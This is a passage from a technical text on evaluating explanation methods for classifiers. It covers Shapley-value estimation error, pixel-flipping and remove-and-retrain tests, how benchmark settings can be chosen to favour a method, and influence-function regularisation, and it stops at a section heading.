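In the digit experiment described earlier, Kernel SHAP came last of three methods when the test blurred pixels. That score alone can't tell us whether Shapley values are a poor guide to the classifier, whether Kernel SHAP needed more samples, or whether its removal rule didn't match the one in the test. The gap between an estimate and the value we want has two parts:

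estimate − value wanted = (estimate − exact value under the rule used) + (exact value under the rule used − value wanted)

More samples shrink only the first bracket. If a benchmark scored marginal estimates against conditional values in the two-feature example, the error would converge to 0.25 per feature.

Computing exact values on small problems isolates the first bracket. With 16 features there are 65,536 sets, often few enough to evaluate in full. If exact Shapley values score better than the rival method but the estimates score worse, the benchmark has mostly measured sampling error. If the exact values also score worse, more samples won't help. Exact checks now extend beyond trees and tiny problems. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact marginal values, or tight bounds on them, for small neural networks.

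*QuadraSHAP* (2026) runs this kind of check on text classifiers, using the same model output and background data for every method. Kernel SHAP's worst error within a text was 10–43% of the largest attribution, depending on the collection of texts, and a simpler sampling method's was 16–84%. The experiment left out a collection of long film reviews because the sampling methods would have needed too many samples, so the figures probably understate these methods' errors.

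When exact values are unavailable, researchers can keep doubling the number of samples and plot both the attributions and the benchmark score to see whether they level off. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below, for example, 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest attribution. Chen and colleagues warn that features with similar attributions may still change rank after that point, so for tests that remove features in order of importance, it would be safer to keep sampling until the order settles. A flat curve doesn't show whether the method estimates the intended quantity, as path-dependent Tree SHAP illustrates.

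Comparisons between estimators need equal numbers of model calls. In a ten-feature experiment in *Shapley Values* (2025), paired Kernel SHAP was the better choice per evaluation of the value function v, although paired permutation sampling had a much lower standard deviation for the same number of samples. Each permutation sample took 20 evaluations, while each Kernel SHAP sample took two. Under the marginal rule, each evaluation also takes one model call per background row, so 1,000 feature sets with 100 background rows take 100,000 calls.

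*ShapleyOG* (2026) uses a protocol that other benchmarks could copy. It counts every evaluation, including those used to set up the estimator, and records the error at successively doubled budgets up to 8,192, with 30 seeds per problem. It times the estimator's own computation separately, which matters when the model runs quickly and a complicated estimator takes up most of the time.

Chen and colleagues recommend that any analysis based on Shapley values report the removal rule, the background data and the estimation method, and discuss convergence. When comparing methods, it also makes sense to redraw the background rows several times to check whether the ranking depends on which rows were sampled.

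## Why pixel-flipping tests contradict one another

In the digit experiment, Wickstrøm and colleagues used a form of pixel flipping, the standard test of a heatmap's faithfulness. Which explanation method scored best depended on what replaced the removed pixels. The order of removal also matters, and changing either the replacement or the order can move the best method to the bottom of the ranking.

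### The test and its two orders

Pixel flipping has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels, or segments of neighbouring pixels, by the importance that the heatmap gives them.
2. Remove them one after another in that order, putting something else in their place.
3. Record the classifier's output for the original class after each removal.
4. Take the area under the resulting curve, which is the average output over all the steps.

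If the test removes the most important pixels first, a good heatmap makes the output fall early, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) defines the test this way. If the test removes the least important pixels first, the output should stay high for as long as possible, so a larger area is better.

Suppose an image has four segments. Removing the most important segments first gives outputs of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an area of 0.34. Removing the least important first gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, an area of 0.66. Insertion, one of the scores in the heatmap study, adds the most important segments first. With the same fill, it produces the same images as removing the least important first, in reverse order, so it gives the same area.

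The most-first area depends mainly on whether the heatmap's top few segments are right, and the least-first area on whether the bottom ones are. Some disagreement between the two orders is therefore expected, but in practice they disagree much more than this difference would explain.

### How the winner changes

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) ranks three common methods in four versions of the test. Two of them, Saliency and LRP, also appeared in the digit experiment. The third, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one. The removal rule either pastes in pieces of a random training image or uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill the gap with something that suits the surroundings.

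| Removal rule | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | Most important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Training image | Least important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

LRP beats Saliency in every row. Only integrated gradients switches between first and last place. Changing either the removal rule or the order alone makes it switch, but changing both leaves its place unchanged.

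(One equation in the paper says that a larger area is better for the most-first order. The paper's figure and its later formulas require the opposite, which is the reading used here.)

The full experiment combined five removal rules, four numbers of segments from 25 to 5,000, and two classifiers, which gave 40 versions of the test. Besides the two rules above, the other three filled the removed segments with the average colour of the dataset, a colour drawn from the same image, or the output of a simple inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels. On 100 ImageNet images, the 40 versions produced 17 different rankings with the most-first order and 23 with the least-first order.

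### Which choices matter most

To compare removal rules, Blücher and colleagues remove segments in random order and measure the area under the resulting curve, R. A high R means that the classifier still recognises the original class in heavily altered images. They take this as a sign that its outputs on those images are reliable. The first column of numbers below gives the variation in R that each choice caused. The other two columns give the correlation between each choice and how closely the resulting ranking matched the most common ranking.

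| Choice | Variation in R | Most-first rankings | Least-first rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rule | 0.188 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of segments | 0.074 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Classifier | 0.055 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Shape of segments | 0.037 | not tested | not tested |

The removal rule changes R about two and a half times as much as the number of segments does, but the number of segments affects the rankings at least as much as the removal rule. The comparison even favours the removal rule, because Blücher and colleagues tried every ordering of the five rules and kept the highest correlation. A benchmark that varies the removal rule but keeps the number of segments fixed would miss a large part of the instability.

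Both classifiers were ResNet-50 models and differed only in how they were trained. The one trained with the newer method still predicted the right class when flat patches of colour covered most of the image, probably because its training had included heavily altered images. The other's confidence fell much sooner. A patch that a person sees as an obvious hole may therefore affect one network's predictions far more than another's.

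### Combining the two orders

R also limits how far apart the methods can be. If R is 0.2, even a perfect heatmap can beat a random one by at most 0.2 in the most-first order, because outputs can't go below zero, but by up to 0.8 in the least-first order. When R is high, the most-first order allows the larger difference. Blücher and colleagues found that the spread between the methods' curves rose with R in the most-first order (a correlation of 0.88) and fell with R in the least-first order (−0.92).

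This explains much of the table of winners. Pieces of other images confuse the classifier, so R is low and the methods' scores can differ more in the least-first order. The diffusion model keeps R high, so the scores can differ more in the most-first order. Those two rows both rank LRP first, then Saliency, then integrated gradients. The contradictions come from the other two rows, where the scores can differ only a little.

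Blücher and colleagues therefore add the gains over a random order from both sides and call the sum the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

SRG = (least-first area − R) + (R − most-first area) = least-first area − most-first area

For the invented image, SRG is 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. Subtracting R can't change a ranking by itself, because R is the same for every method in a given version of the test. The improvement comes from adding the results for the two orders, because when one order barely separates the methods, the other largely determines the ranking.

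With SRG, the 40 versions produced seven different rankings, down from 17 and 23, and the remaining changes were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Scores also varied less. The standard deviation of LRP's score across the 40 versions was about 0.02 for SRG, compared with 0.10 for the most-first gain and 0.11 for the least-first gain. SRG also lets researchers use a fill that needs little compute, whereas the most-first order alone gives trustworthy results only with something like the compute-intensive diffusion model.

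### When the shape of the hole gives away the class

When a classifier trained on whole photographs is given one full of grey holes, its output may fall because the image is unlike its training data, not because the evidence is gone. An older method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), addresses this problem. Proposed by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, it removes the pixels a heatmap ranks as most important from every image and trains a new classifier on the results. If the new classifier is still accurate, the heatmap is supposed to have missed important evidence.

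Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this reasoning is flawed because the new classifier can learn from the shape of the removed regions. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after removal and filling. The mutual information I(x′; C) measures how many bits of information about the class the filled image contains, and it largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be.

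We can count the information in the image and the mask together in two ways. Starting with the mask gives I(M; C) + I(x′; C | M), where the second term is what the image adds once we know the mask. Starting with the image gives I(x′; C) + I(M; C | x′). The two totals are equal, so

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The first term on the right is the evidence left in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information the filled image hides. If the filled image shows where the holes are, the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

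Rong and colleagues use the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right, where both classes are equally common and the backgrounds carry no clue. A perfect heatmap marks the object, so the test removes exactly the object. If the fill is black, the position of the hole still reveals the class. The terms are 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the new classifier can reach 100% accuracy, so the test would give a perfect heatmap the worst possible mark. If the fill were undetectable, the terms would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and accuracy would drop to 50%, as it should.

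The leak is large on real images too. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but gave it only the masks, without pixel values. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network given the full images. A second network could tell almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced with a constant colour. In most-first ROAR, a method could therefore score worse because its masks follow the objects closely.

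### Filling holes from their neighbours

Their remedy is a fill that is hard to detect. Noisy linear imputation sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

removed pixel = ⅙ × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + ¹⁄₁₂ × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

Some of those neighbours may also be missing, so the procedure writes one equation per removed pixel and solves them all together. It then adds a little random noise, because otherwise a network could learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages. Rong and colleagues call the test with this fill and without retraining ROAD, for remove and debias. They compared rankings of eight methods on CIFAR-10, using Spearman's rank correlation:

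| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Two orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Two orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the constant fill, the ranking from one removal order did not predict the ranking from the other. One version of integrated gradients, averaged over noisy copies of the image, ranked best of four variants when the least important pixels were removed first and worst when the most important were removed first. With the new fill, it ranked best in both orders.

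The last two rows support skipping the retraining. Testing one method took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD. But all eight methods are variants of two gradient methods, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, so the correlations may differ for a more varied set. Agreement with the retrained ranking is also reassuring only if that ranking is correct.

A classifier that isn't retrained can't learn to predict the class from the masks, but the outline of a hole can still leak information by looking like the object. Blücher and colleagues saw signs of this when R rose for all three of their simplest fills with segments that followed object contours. Square segments may be safer with such fills, even though segments that follow contours look more sensible.

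Rong and colleagues don't expect the two orders to agree perfectly, since a method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. SRG can obscure this difference because it can give the same score to a method that is good at the top of the ranking and one that is good at the bottom. A user who only looks at the brightest spots of a heatmap should care more about the most-first result, so papers that report SRG should also report the most-first and least-first results separately.

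### Comparing an explanation with its inverse

In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) extend the idea behind SRG to other scores. They reverse an explanation's ranking, so that the most important feature gets the lowest value and the least important the highest. For example, (0.1, −0.1, 9.0, 4.0) becomes (4.0, 9.0, −0.1, 0.1). Their quality gap is the original's score minus the inverse's. For their version of pixel flipping, this gap is the least-first area minus the most-first area, which is SRG.

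Subtracting the score of the inverse ranking from an explanation's score is meant to tell a user whether the explanation is good for a particular prediction. If the output stays high as pixels are flipped, the classifier may only be hard to confuse. In that case the inverse also does well, and the gap is small. The usual alternative is to subtract the score of a random explanation, but a single random ranking may happen to be good or bad.

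Eiras-Franco and colleagues compared the two by enumerating all 3,628,800 rankings of ten features in a small dataset. The quality gap put 85% of pairs in the same order as the original score (Kendall's τ = 0.70). Subtracting the average score of random explanations required more than six random explanations to match that agreement, while the gap requires only one extra evaluation.

This test favors agreement with the original score, so it can't show whether that score was any good. The second experiment is a better check of that. It makes small changes to the model or the input, which shouldn't affect a reliable score much, and then disruptive changes, which should. On a scale from 0 to 1, pixel flipping on ImageNet scored 0.85 with the quality gap and 0.63 with the random comparison. Two scores that check whether a heatmap falls on the object hardly changed, going from 0.59 to 0.57 and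 from 0.60 to 0.62. These results give little reason to use the gap for those two scores. They modestly support using it to fix pixel flipping, since the experiment covered only three gradient-based methods.

### Does a consistent ranking have to be correct?

A test that ranks explanation methods consistently does not necessarily measure faithfulness. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested heatmap methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 fills for the missing pixels. Rankings by deletion changed a lot with the fill, while rankings by insertion were much more stable. But insertion starts from a blank or blurred image, and about 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion mostly gives high scores to heatmaps that quickly make the image look normal again. If so, its rankings would be stable but would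 reflect something other than faithfulness.

A pixel-flipping test can even rank a random order above an explanation method. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked up to 9,000 pixels per image, about 18%, and at first a random order lowered the classifier's score faster than Grad-CAM's order did. Random masking leaves scattered holes, which seem to disturb the network more than masking the one solid region that Grad-CAM marks. When the researchers scattered the holes inside the region that Grad-CAM rated highest, the score fell faster than with either order, so both location and scatter mattered. Methods that mark isolated pixels may therefore have a lasting advantage unrelated to finding the evidence.

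SRG has a deeper limit, because which input matters more can depend on the value that replaces a removed input. Let a model's output be 3x₁ + x₂ and its input be x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.9, on a scale where 0 is grey and −1 is black. Turning x₁ grey lowers the output by 0.3 and turning x₂ grey lowers it by 0.9, so x₂ matters more if removal means grey. Turning x₁ black lowers the output by 3.3 and turning x₂ black lowers it by 1.9, so x₁ matters more if removal means black.

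Saliency uses only the weights, 3 and 1, and ranks x₁ first. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0.3 and 0.9, which ranks x₂ first. Gradient times input has an SRG of 0.20 with grey and −0.47 with black, while Saliency has −0.20 and 0.47. The better method therefore depends on the replacement colour, even though both orders of removal agree on the winner for each colour. Picard and colleagues report a similar result for linear models in general. They find that gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the best methods when zero replaces a feature, and that Saliency and SmoothGrad are the best when the test adds uniform noise. A measure that ranked the methods the same way under both replacement rules would therefore be wrong for one of the rules.

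The same reversal appears in Blücher and colleagues' own appendix, where they computed Shapley values with several removal rules and scored them by SRG. Shapley values based on the average colour scored 0.04 higher than those based on inpainting when the test filled segments with the average colour, but 0.07 lower when the test used inpainting. SRG doesn't fully separate the score from the removal rule, although both versions beat LRP and the gradient methods in the main comparison. Picard and colleagues tested more methods and a wider range of fills, and also found that SRG rankings still varied.

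SRG is an improvement because it removes contradictions that arise when scores under one flipping order span too narrow a range to distinguish the methods. It can't remove contradictions between removal rules that measure different things.

Choosing the rule by how natural the images look doesn't settle the matter either. Blücher and colleagues favour fills that give a high R, because the classifier still recognises what is left, whereas Picard and colleagues favour fills that lower the network's outputs, because a fall means the information is gone. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap marks the snow, but when the test removes it, a generator fills the gap with new snow, so the output stays high and the heatmap scores badly. A high R would then mean that the fill had restored the evidence. Picard and colleagues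 instead build a fill for each network, an image that brings the activity just before its last layer close to zero. They report a better trade-off between removing information and keeping images familiar, though using a different fill for each network makes results harder to compare across networks.

The best evidence that a test is correct comes from cases where the right ranking is already known. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) add increasing amounts of random noise to one method's explanations, so that each version should be worse than the one before. A good test should recover this ranking. They found that a standard removal test sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the ground truth, and that their own test recovered the ranking better than earlier tests across images, text and time series. Recovering the ranking doesn't prove that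 a test can rank two different methods, since noise is only one way for an explanation to be bad. But it is a minimum requirement, and agreement between the two orders doesn't replace it.

### Changing the classifier instead of the test

F-Fidelity is robust partly because Zheng and colleagues first train the classifier a little more on images with randomly chosen parts missing. The test then never removes a larger share of an image than was missing in that training. Because the missing parts are chosen at random, their positions don't reveal the class. One extra round of training serves every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs a new classifier for each.

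Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, go further and change the classifier's original training. They add training images with masked or blurred regions and images with small adversarial changes, and they use a loss function that discourages overconfidence. They then rank 12 explanation methods for each image and measure how well the rankings agree across images, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance.

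With all three changes, alpha rose by 0.08 on average over five datasets and eight scores, but individual results varied widely. With the masked images and the new loss, alpha for one score on a dataset of cars rose from 0.07 to 0.36, while for another it fell from 0.53 to 0.42. All three changes together also lowered accuracy on bird photographs from 76.6% to 70.0%, and they require four batches of images per training step instead of one.

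When the ranking of methods varies less from image to image, a benchmark needs fewer images. But the retrained classifier may rely on different evidence from the original, so the results show which method explains a classifier trained to tolerate missing pixels well. A hospital that wants to explain the classifier it already uses would have to assume that the same ranking holds for it. Consistent rankings aren't always desirable either, since one method may be better for small objects and another for large ones.

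### What recent papers report

Some recent papers report more than one version of the test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports insertion, deletion and the difference between them, along with ROAR and ROAD. If a method does well on all of these, its lead is less likely to come from a quirk of one test, although several of the scores share weaknesses.

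*MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains a newer family of image classifiers, uses a simpler test. It names the average colour as the main fill in advance, scores 1,000 held-out images by the gap between the two orders, and then repeats the test with blurring on the same heatmaps. Two fills are far fewer than 40, but because the main one was named beforehand, nobody could have picked it for its result.

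## When test settings are chosen to favour one method

Anyone who knows how the results of a pixel-flipping test depend on its settings can choose settings that favour one method. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this choice as a search problem and measure how much the search can favour a method using only settings common in published work.

### Two searches

Their first search, "intra-manipulation", looks for the setting that gives one method its best score. The second, "inter-manipulation", looks for the setting that puts one method furthest ahead of its rivals. For a favoured method m, they write the second search as choosing a from the set of defensible settings to maximise

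F(f, x, eₘ, a, b, c) − Σ F(f, x, eₘ′, a, b, c)

where the sum runs over the rival methods m′. The formula assumes that high scores are good. In their experiments low scores are good, so the signs have to be reversed.

Even then, the formula doesn't fit the published results. For Kernel SHAP on MNIST, it gives 21.48 at the original setting and only 10.26 at the setting the search chose. All twelve published results fit a search for the largest average lead, which is the rivals' mean score minus the favoured method's. A method can have a positive average lead and still lose to one of its rivals.

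The experiments compare LRP, Saliency and Kernel SHAP on 1,000 digits, 1,000 small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), 500 chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and 100 ImageNet photographs. Each dataset has its own 18 combinations of step size, removal rule and normalisation. The removal rules are Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blurring. On the small images, each step replaces 14, 28 or 56 pixels. The experiments start from the middle step size with uniform noise and no normalisation.

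There may really be only nine different settings. The score depends on the order in which pixels are removed, so a normalisation that keeps this order, such as dividing every value by the largest one, can't change the score.

### What the searches found

Each cell gives the winner after a search, with its score and the runner-up's score.

| Dataset | Winner at the start | Search favouring LRP | Search favouring Saliency | Search favouring Kernel SHAP |
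|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP, 37.79 to 46.23 | Saliency, 41.57 to 49.25 | Saliency, 9.72 to 11.53 |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency, 34.75 to 35.42 | Saliency, 31.83 to 37.36 | Saliency, 31.83 to 37.36 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP, 43.53 to 45.30 | Saliency, 19.61 to 19.99 | Kernel SHAP, 19.55 to 19.95 |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency, 123.93 to 128.02 | Saliency, 147.56 to 167.14 | Saliency, 74.21 to 74.66 |

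Three of the twelve searches changed the winner. On the X-rays, each of the three methods can be made to win, but Saliency and Kernel SHAP beat each other by only about 2%, and the scores have no error bars. LRP's drop from first place to last, about six points behind both other methods, is a clearer change.

Four searches favoured a method that was already ahead. In three of them, the lead grew only because the scale of the scores changed. The score appears to be a sum over steps, not divided by the number of steps, so replacing 14 pixels at a time instead of 28 doubles the steps and roughly doubles every score. On MNIST, Saliency's lead over Kernel SHAP grew from 3.71 to 7.68 points, but its score stayed at about 84% of Kernel SHAP's. The relative lead widened only on ImageNet, from 3% to 12%.

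The same problem inflates the results of the first search. Saliency's score on the X-rays fell by a factor of 5.5, from 23.28 to 4.23, and larger steps alone could account for a factor of two.

The other five searches failed. On ImageNet, the best average lead was −0.07 for LRP and −0.09 for Kernel SHAP. A method in first place always has a positive average lead, so if the searches covered all 18 settings, Saliency came first in every one. That is better evidence for Saliency than a win under one setting, because the searches were deliberately looking for a counterexample, but it rests on only 100 images and one network. By the same reasoning, Kernel SHAP can't win on MNIST. The two failures on FashionMNIST are weaker evidence because the favoured method had a positive average lead both times. It lost to Saliency, but it may have won under another setting where its average lead was smaller.

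Kernel SHAP's starting score on FashionMNIST is 18.28 in one of the paper's tables and 21.45 in three others, but Saliency wins with either value. The correct value is probably 18.28, because in the search that favoured Saliency, the scores of LRP and Saliency are 2.04 and 2.03 times their starting values, and Kernel SHAP's score of 37.36 is 2.04 times 18.28.

Karagoz and colleagues list forty ways of computing a score that compares a heatmap with a marked region, so such scores may be as easy to manipulate as others. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that they are harder to manipulate, because they usually have one setting or none.

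### The same bias without intent

Authors can favour their own method without running a search for favourable settings. Suppose three methods are equally good and the winner under each setting is random and independent of the others. The authors' method wins under any one setting with probability 1/3, but under at least one of five settings with probability 1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87. Results under real settings are related, so the true probability would be lower, but reporting only the best of several settings still favours the authors' method.

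Each decision can seem reasonable at the time. Researchers whose method loses under noise may look at the noisy images, decide that they are unrealistic and switch to blurring, though they might never have looked if their method had won. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes the statistical version of this argument, the garden of forking paths, in which choosing a test after seeing the data can invalidate its result even if the researchers ran only that test.

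In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues measured how much test settings affect the ranking of 13 methods that predict how long cancer patients survive. They compared the methods under every combination of nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways of handling failed runs and four ways of aggregating results across datasets, which made 288 versions of the benchmark. Eight methods came first in at least one version, and four others reached second at best. The remaining method, a reference that ignores all information about the individual patient, ranked as high as third.

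Trying all 288 versions to favour one method would be deliberate cheating, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more ordinary process. They took the four choices one at a time and kept the option that ranked a given method highest. Eight methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 needed at most two changes. The methods were still not interchangeable, since one ranked first or second in about half of all versions. These are prediction methods, which researchers can score against known outcomes. Explanation methods usually lack such outcomes, so researchers have even more freedom in choosing the test.

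Readers may not be able to tell from a finished paper that its test settings were chosen to favour one method. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that AI agents reached opposing conclusions from an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had also analysed. Even so, 86% of the agents' reports passed an independent methodological review by AI, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. Agents also make it easy to try many analyses.

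### Averaging ranks over settings

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the mean resilience rank. It ranks the M methods under every setting in the defensible set A, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest, and averages the ranks:

r = (1/|A|) × Σ R(scores under setting a) / M

R turns the scores into ranks, and the sum runs over all settings a in A. Low scores are good, so low ranks are too. With three methods, the worst possible value is 2/3, although the paper gives it as 1.

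The paper gives all three MNIST scores for five settings, which are enough for an example. Ranks are in brackets.

| Setting | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting point (uniform noise) | 25.19 (2) | 20.23 (0) | 23.94 (1) |
| 2. Blurring instead of noise | 19.31 (0) | 22.96 (1) | 24.87 (2) |
| 3. Search favouring LRP | 37.79 (0) | 46.23 (1) | 50.77 (2) |
| 4. Search favouring Saliency | 51.41 (2) | 41.57 (0) | 49.25 (1) |
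| 5. Search favouring Kernel SHAP | 12.07 (2) | 9.72 (0) | 11.53 (1) |
| Mean resilience rank | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

LRP's ranks add up to 6, and 6/5 divided by 3 is 0.40. The average uses every setting, so nobody can improve it by reporting only the setting that favours their method. But it still depends on which settings and methods are included.

Scores under setting 4 are almost exactly double those under setting 1, and scores under setting 5 are almost exactly half, so these three are probably the same kind of test with different numbers of steps. Saliency ranks first under all three. Without settings 4 and 5, LRP and Saliency tie at 0.22. The full set of 18 has a similar imbalance, because two of its three removal rules use noise and one uses blurring.

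The choice of other methods in a comparison can change how the two methods of interest rank. Under settings 1 and 2 alone, LRP and Saliency each beat the other once, but their mean ranks are 0.33 and 0.17. The gap comes from Kernel SHAP, which ranks between them under noise and behind both under blurring. Without Kernel SHAP, both have a mean rank of 0.25.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that adding other algorithms to a comparison can produce a statistically significant difference between two that perform equally well. In their example, two algorithms each win on ten of 20 datasets by the same margin. Adding three other algorithms moves their mean ranks to 2 and 3.5, a significant difference under the usual test. Researchers could exploit this by entering weaker variants of their own method. On datasets where their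 method beats an older rival, the variants may also beat the rival and push it several places down. The variants don't lower the new method's rank where the rival wins, because they finish below the new method there.

Ranks also give a poor setting the same weight as a good one. Saliency's win on ImageNet by 0.45 points counts as much as its win by 19.58. If a removal rule barely affects the classifier, the methods' scores will be nearly equal and chance may decide their order, but that order still counts fully in the average. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that choosing among measures of faithfulness is not neutral and needs a justification. Giving all settings equal weight also needs a justification. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on experts to choose the settings, and that a bad choice could make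 manipulation easier.

Their own results show that an average rank may settle little. Across all four datasets, LRP scores 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41. The first two differ by 0.06 of a place, while the standard deviation of Kernel SHAP's rank is almost a full place.

These figures also seem to contain an error. On ImageNet, LRP has a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.00, but a method that always has the same rank among three can only score 0, 0.33 or 0.67. Saliency has the worst mean on ImageNet, 0.41, although it came first under all four settings for which the paper gives scores, and probably under all 18. These averages therefore don't reliably show that LRP is the best of the three.

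Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two algorithms being compared. For explanation methods, the simplest equivalent is to count the settings in which one beats the other. LRP beats Saliency in two of the five settings above. This count shouldn't come with a p-value, because a designed grid of settings is not an independent sample. Mahale computes no p-values across settings for this reason.

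*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes the "m-value", a measure that also reflects the size of the difference. It is the probability that a plausible analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If the five MNIST settings were the only plausible analyses and were equally likely, the claim that LRP scores at least 15% lower than Saliency would have an m-value of 0.4. Like the mean rank, the m-value depends on which analyses count as plausible.

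### Two removal rules in one score

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) use two removal rules and cite the manipulation study as their reason. Their main score is the insertion area with blurring as the fill minus the deletion area with zeros as the fill, and higher is better. They test Ra-NEM, a new method that trains a second network to produce heatmaps that do well on such scores. For three of their methods on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, they also report the score with a single fill.

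| Fill | RISE | Integrated gradients | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.266 | 0.138 | 0.429 |
| Zeros | 0.267 | 0.191 | 0.466 |
| Blurring | 0.198 | 0.160 | 0.261 |
| Blurring for insertion, zeros for deletion | 0.253 | 0.332 | 0.468 |

Møller and colleagues describe the ranking as apparently stable, and it is stable in the first three rows. In the last row, which is their main result, integrated gradients ranks above RISE, although it ranks below RISE when either fill is used alone.

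We can also calculate the scores for the opposite pairing, with zeros for insertion and blurring for deletion. The two mixed scores contain the same four areas as the two single-fill scores for blurring and zeros, so both pairs have the same sum. If all the scores come from the same images and heatmaps, the opposite pairing would give RISE 0.267 + 0.198 − 0.253 = 0.212 and integrated gradients only 0.019. Which method looks better therefore depends on which fill is used for insertion and which for deletion. The original pairing comes from the 2018 paper that introduced RISE, so it is an inherited convention that happens to hurt RISE in this comparison.

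Ra-NEM comes first in every row, and would still come first with the opposite pairing, at 0.259. Training on all three fills seems to have given it little advantage on the main test, where a version trained only with noise scored 0.465, almost the same as the full version. But a method trained to raise a score may not explain the classifier better. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), a template for documenting evaluation measures, has a "Gaming Risk" field for ways to score well without improving the property the measure is meant to capture. Ra-NEM also did best on a test it wasn't directly trained for, which measures how much of an image must be set to zero before the predicted class changes. On ConvNeXt that share was 21%, against 44% for RISE and 53% for integrated gradients. This test also works by removing parts of the image, so it shares some weaknesses of the scores Ra-NEM was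 trained on.

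## Training-data attribution: solvers and regularisation

Retraining tests training-data attribution more reliably than pixel flipping tests heatmaps. The results still depend heavily on settings, and changing one numerical setting of an influence function can triple its score.

### The influence formula

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. Suppose that training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. Removing one example, z, shifts this minimum. To a first approximation, the parameters move by

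(1/n) × H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a steep direction, losing one example barely moves the minimum, while in a nearly flat one the same push moves it a long way. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the push in each direction by the curvature there. If q is the gradient of the output we want to explain, that output changes by

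(1/n) × qᵀH⁻¹g

Researchers usually drop the factor 1/n, which doesn't affect the ranking of training examples.

For a model with 100 million parameters, H has 10¹⁶ entries, so storing or inverting it is impractical. Solvers instead estimate the vector H⁻¹q by repeatedly multiplying H by other vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few gradient calculations and does not require the full matrix. The same vector works for all the training examples, since the remaining step is a dot product with each example's gradient.

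The inverse may also not exist, because neural networks often have directions with no curvature at all. Regularisation replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix, so each direction gets a weight of 1/(curvature + λ). Take a model with one steep direction, of curvature 10, and one flat direction, of curvature 0.001:

| λ | Weight on steep direction | Weight on flat direction |
|---|---|---|
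| 0.0001 | 0.100 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 91 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 cuts the weight on the flat direction to a tenth and barely changes the weight on the steep one. At λ = 100 the two weights are nearly equal, and the influence score becomes a plain similarity between gradients.

The two ends of this range can give almost unrelated rankings. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier of clothing pictures, for which they could compute both rankings with little numerical error. The ranking of training examples by the inverse Hessian was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking by the effect of one gradient step, which a very large λ approaches.

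### Conjugate gradient and LiSSA

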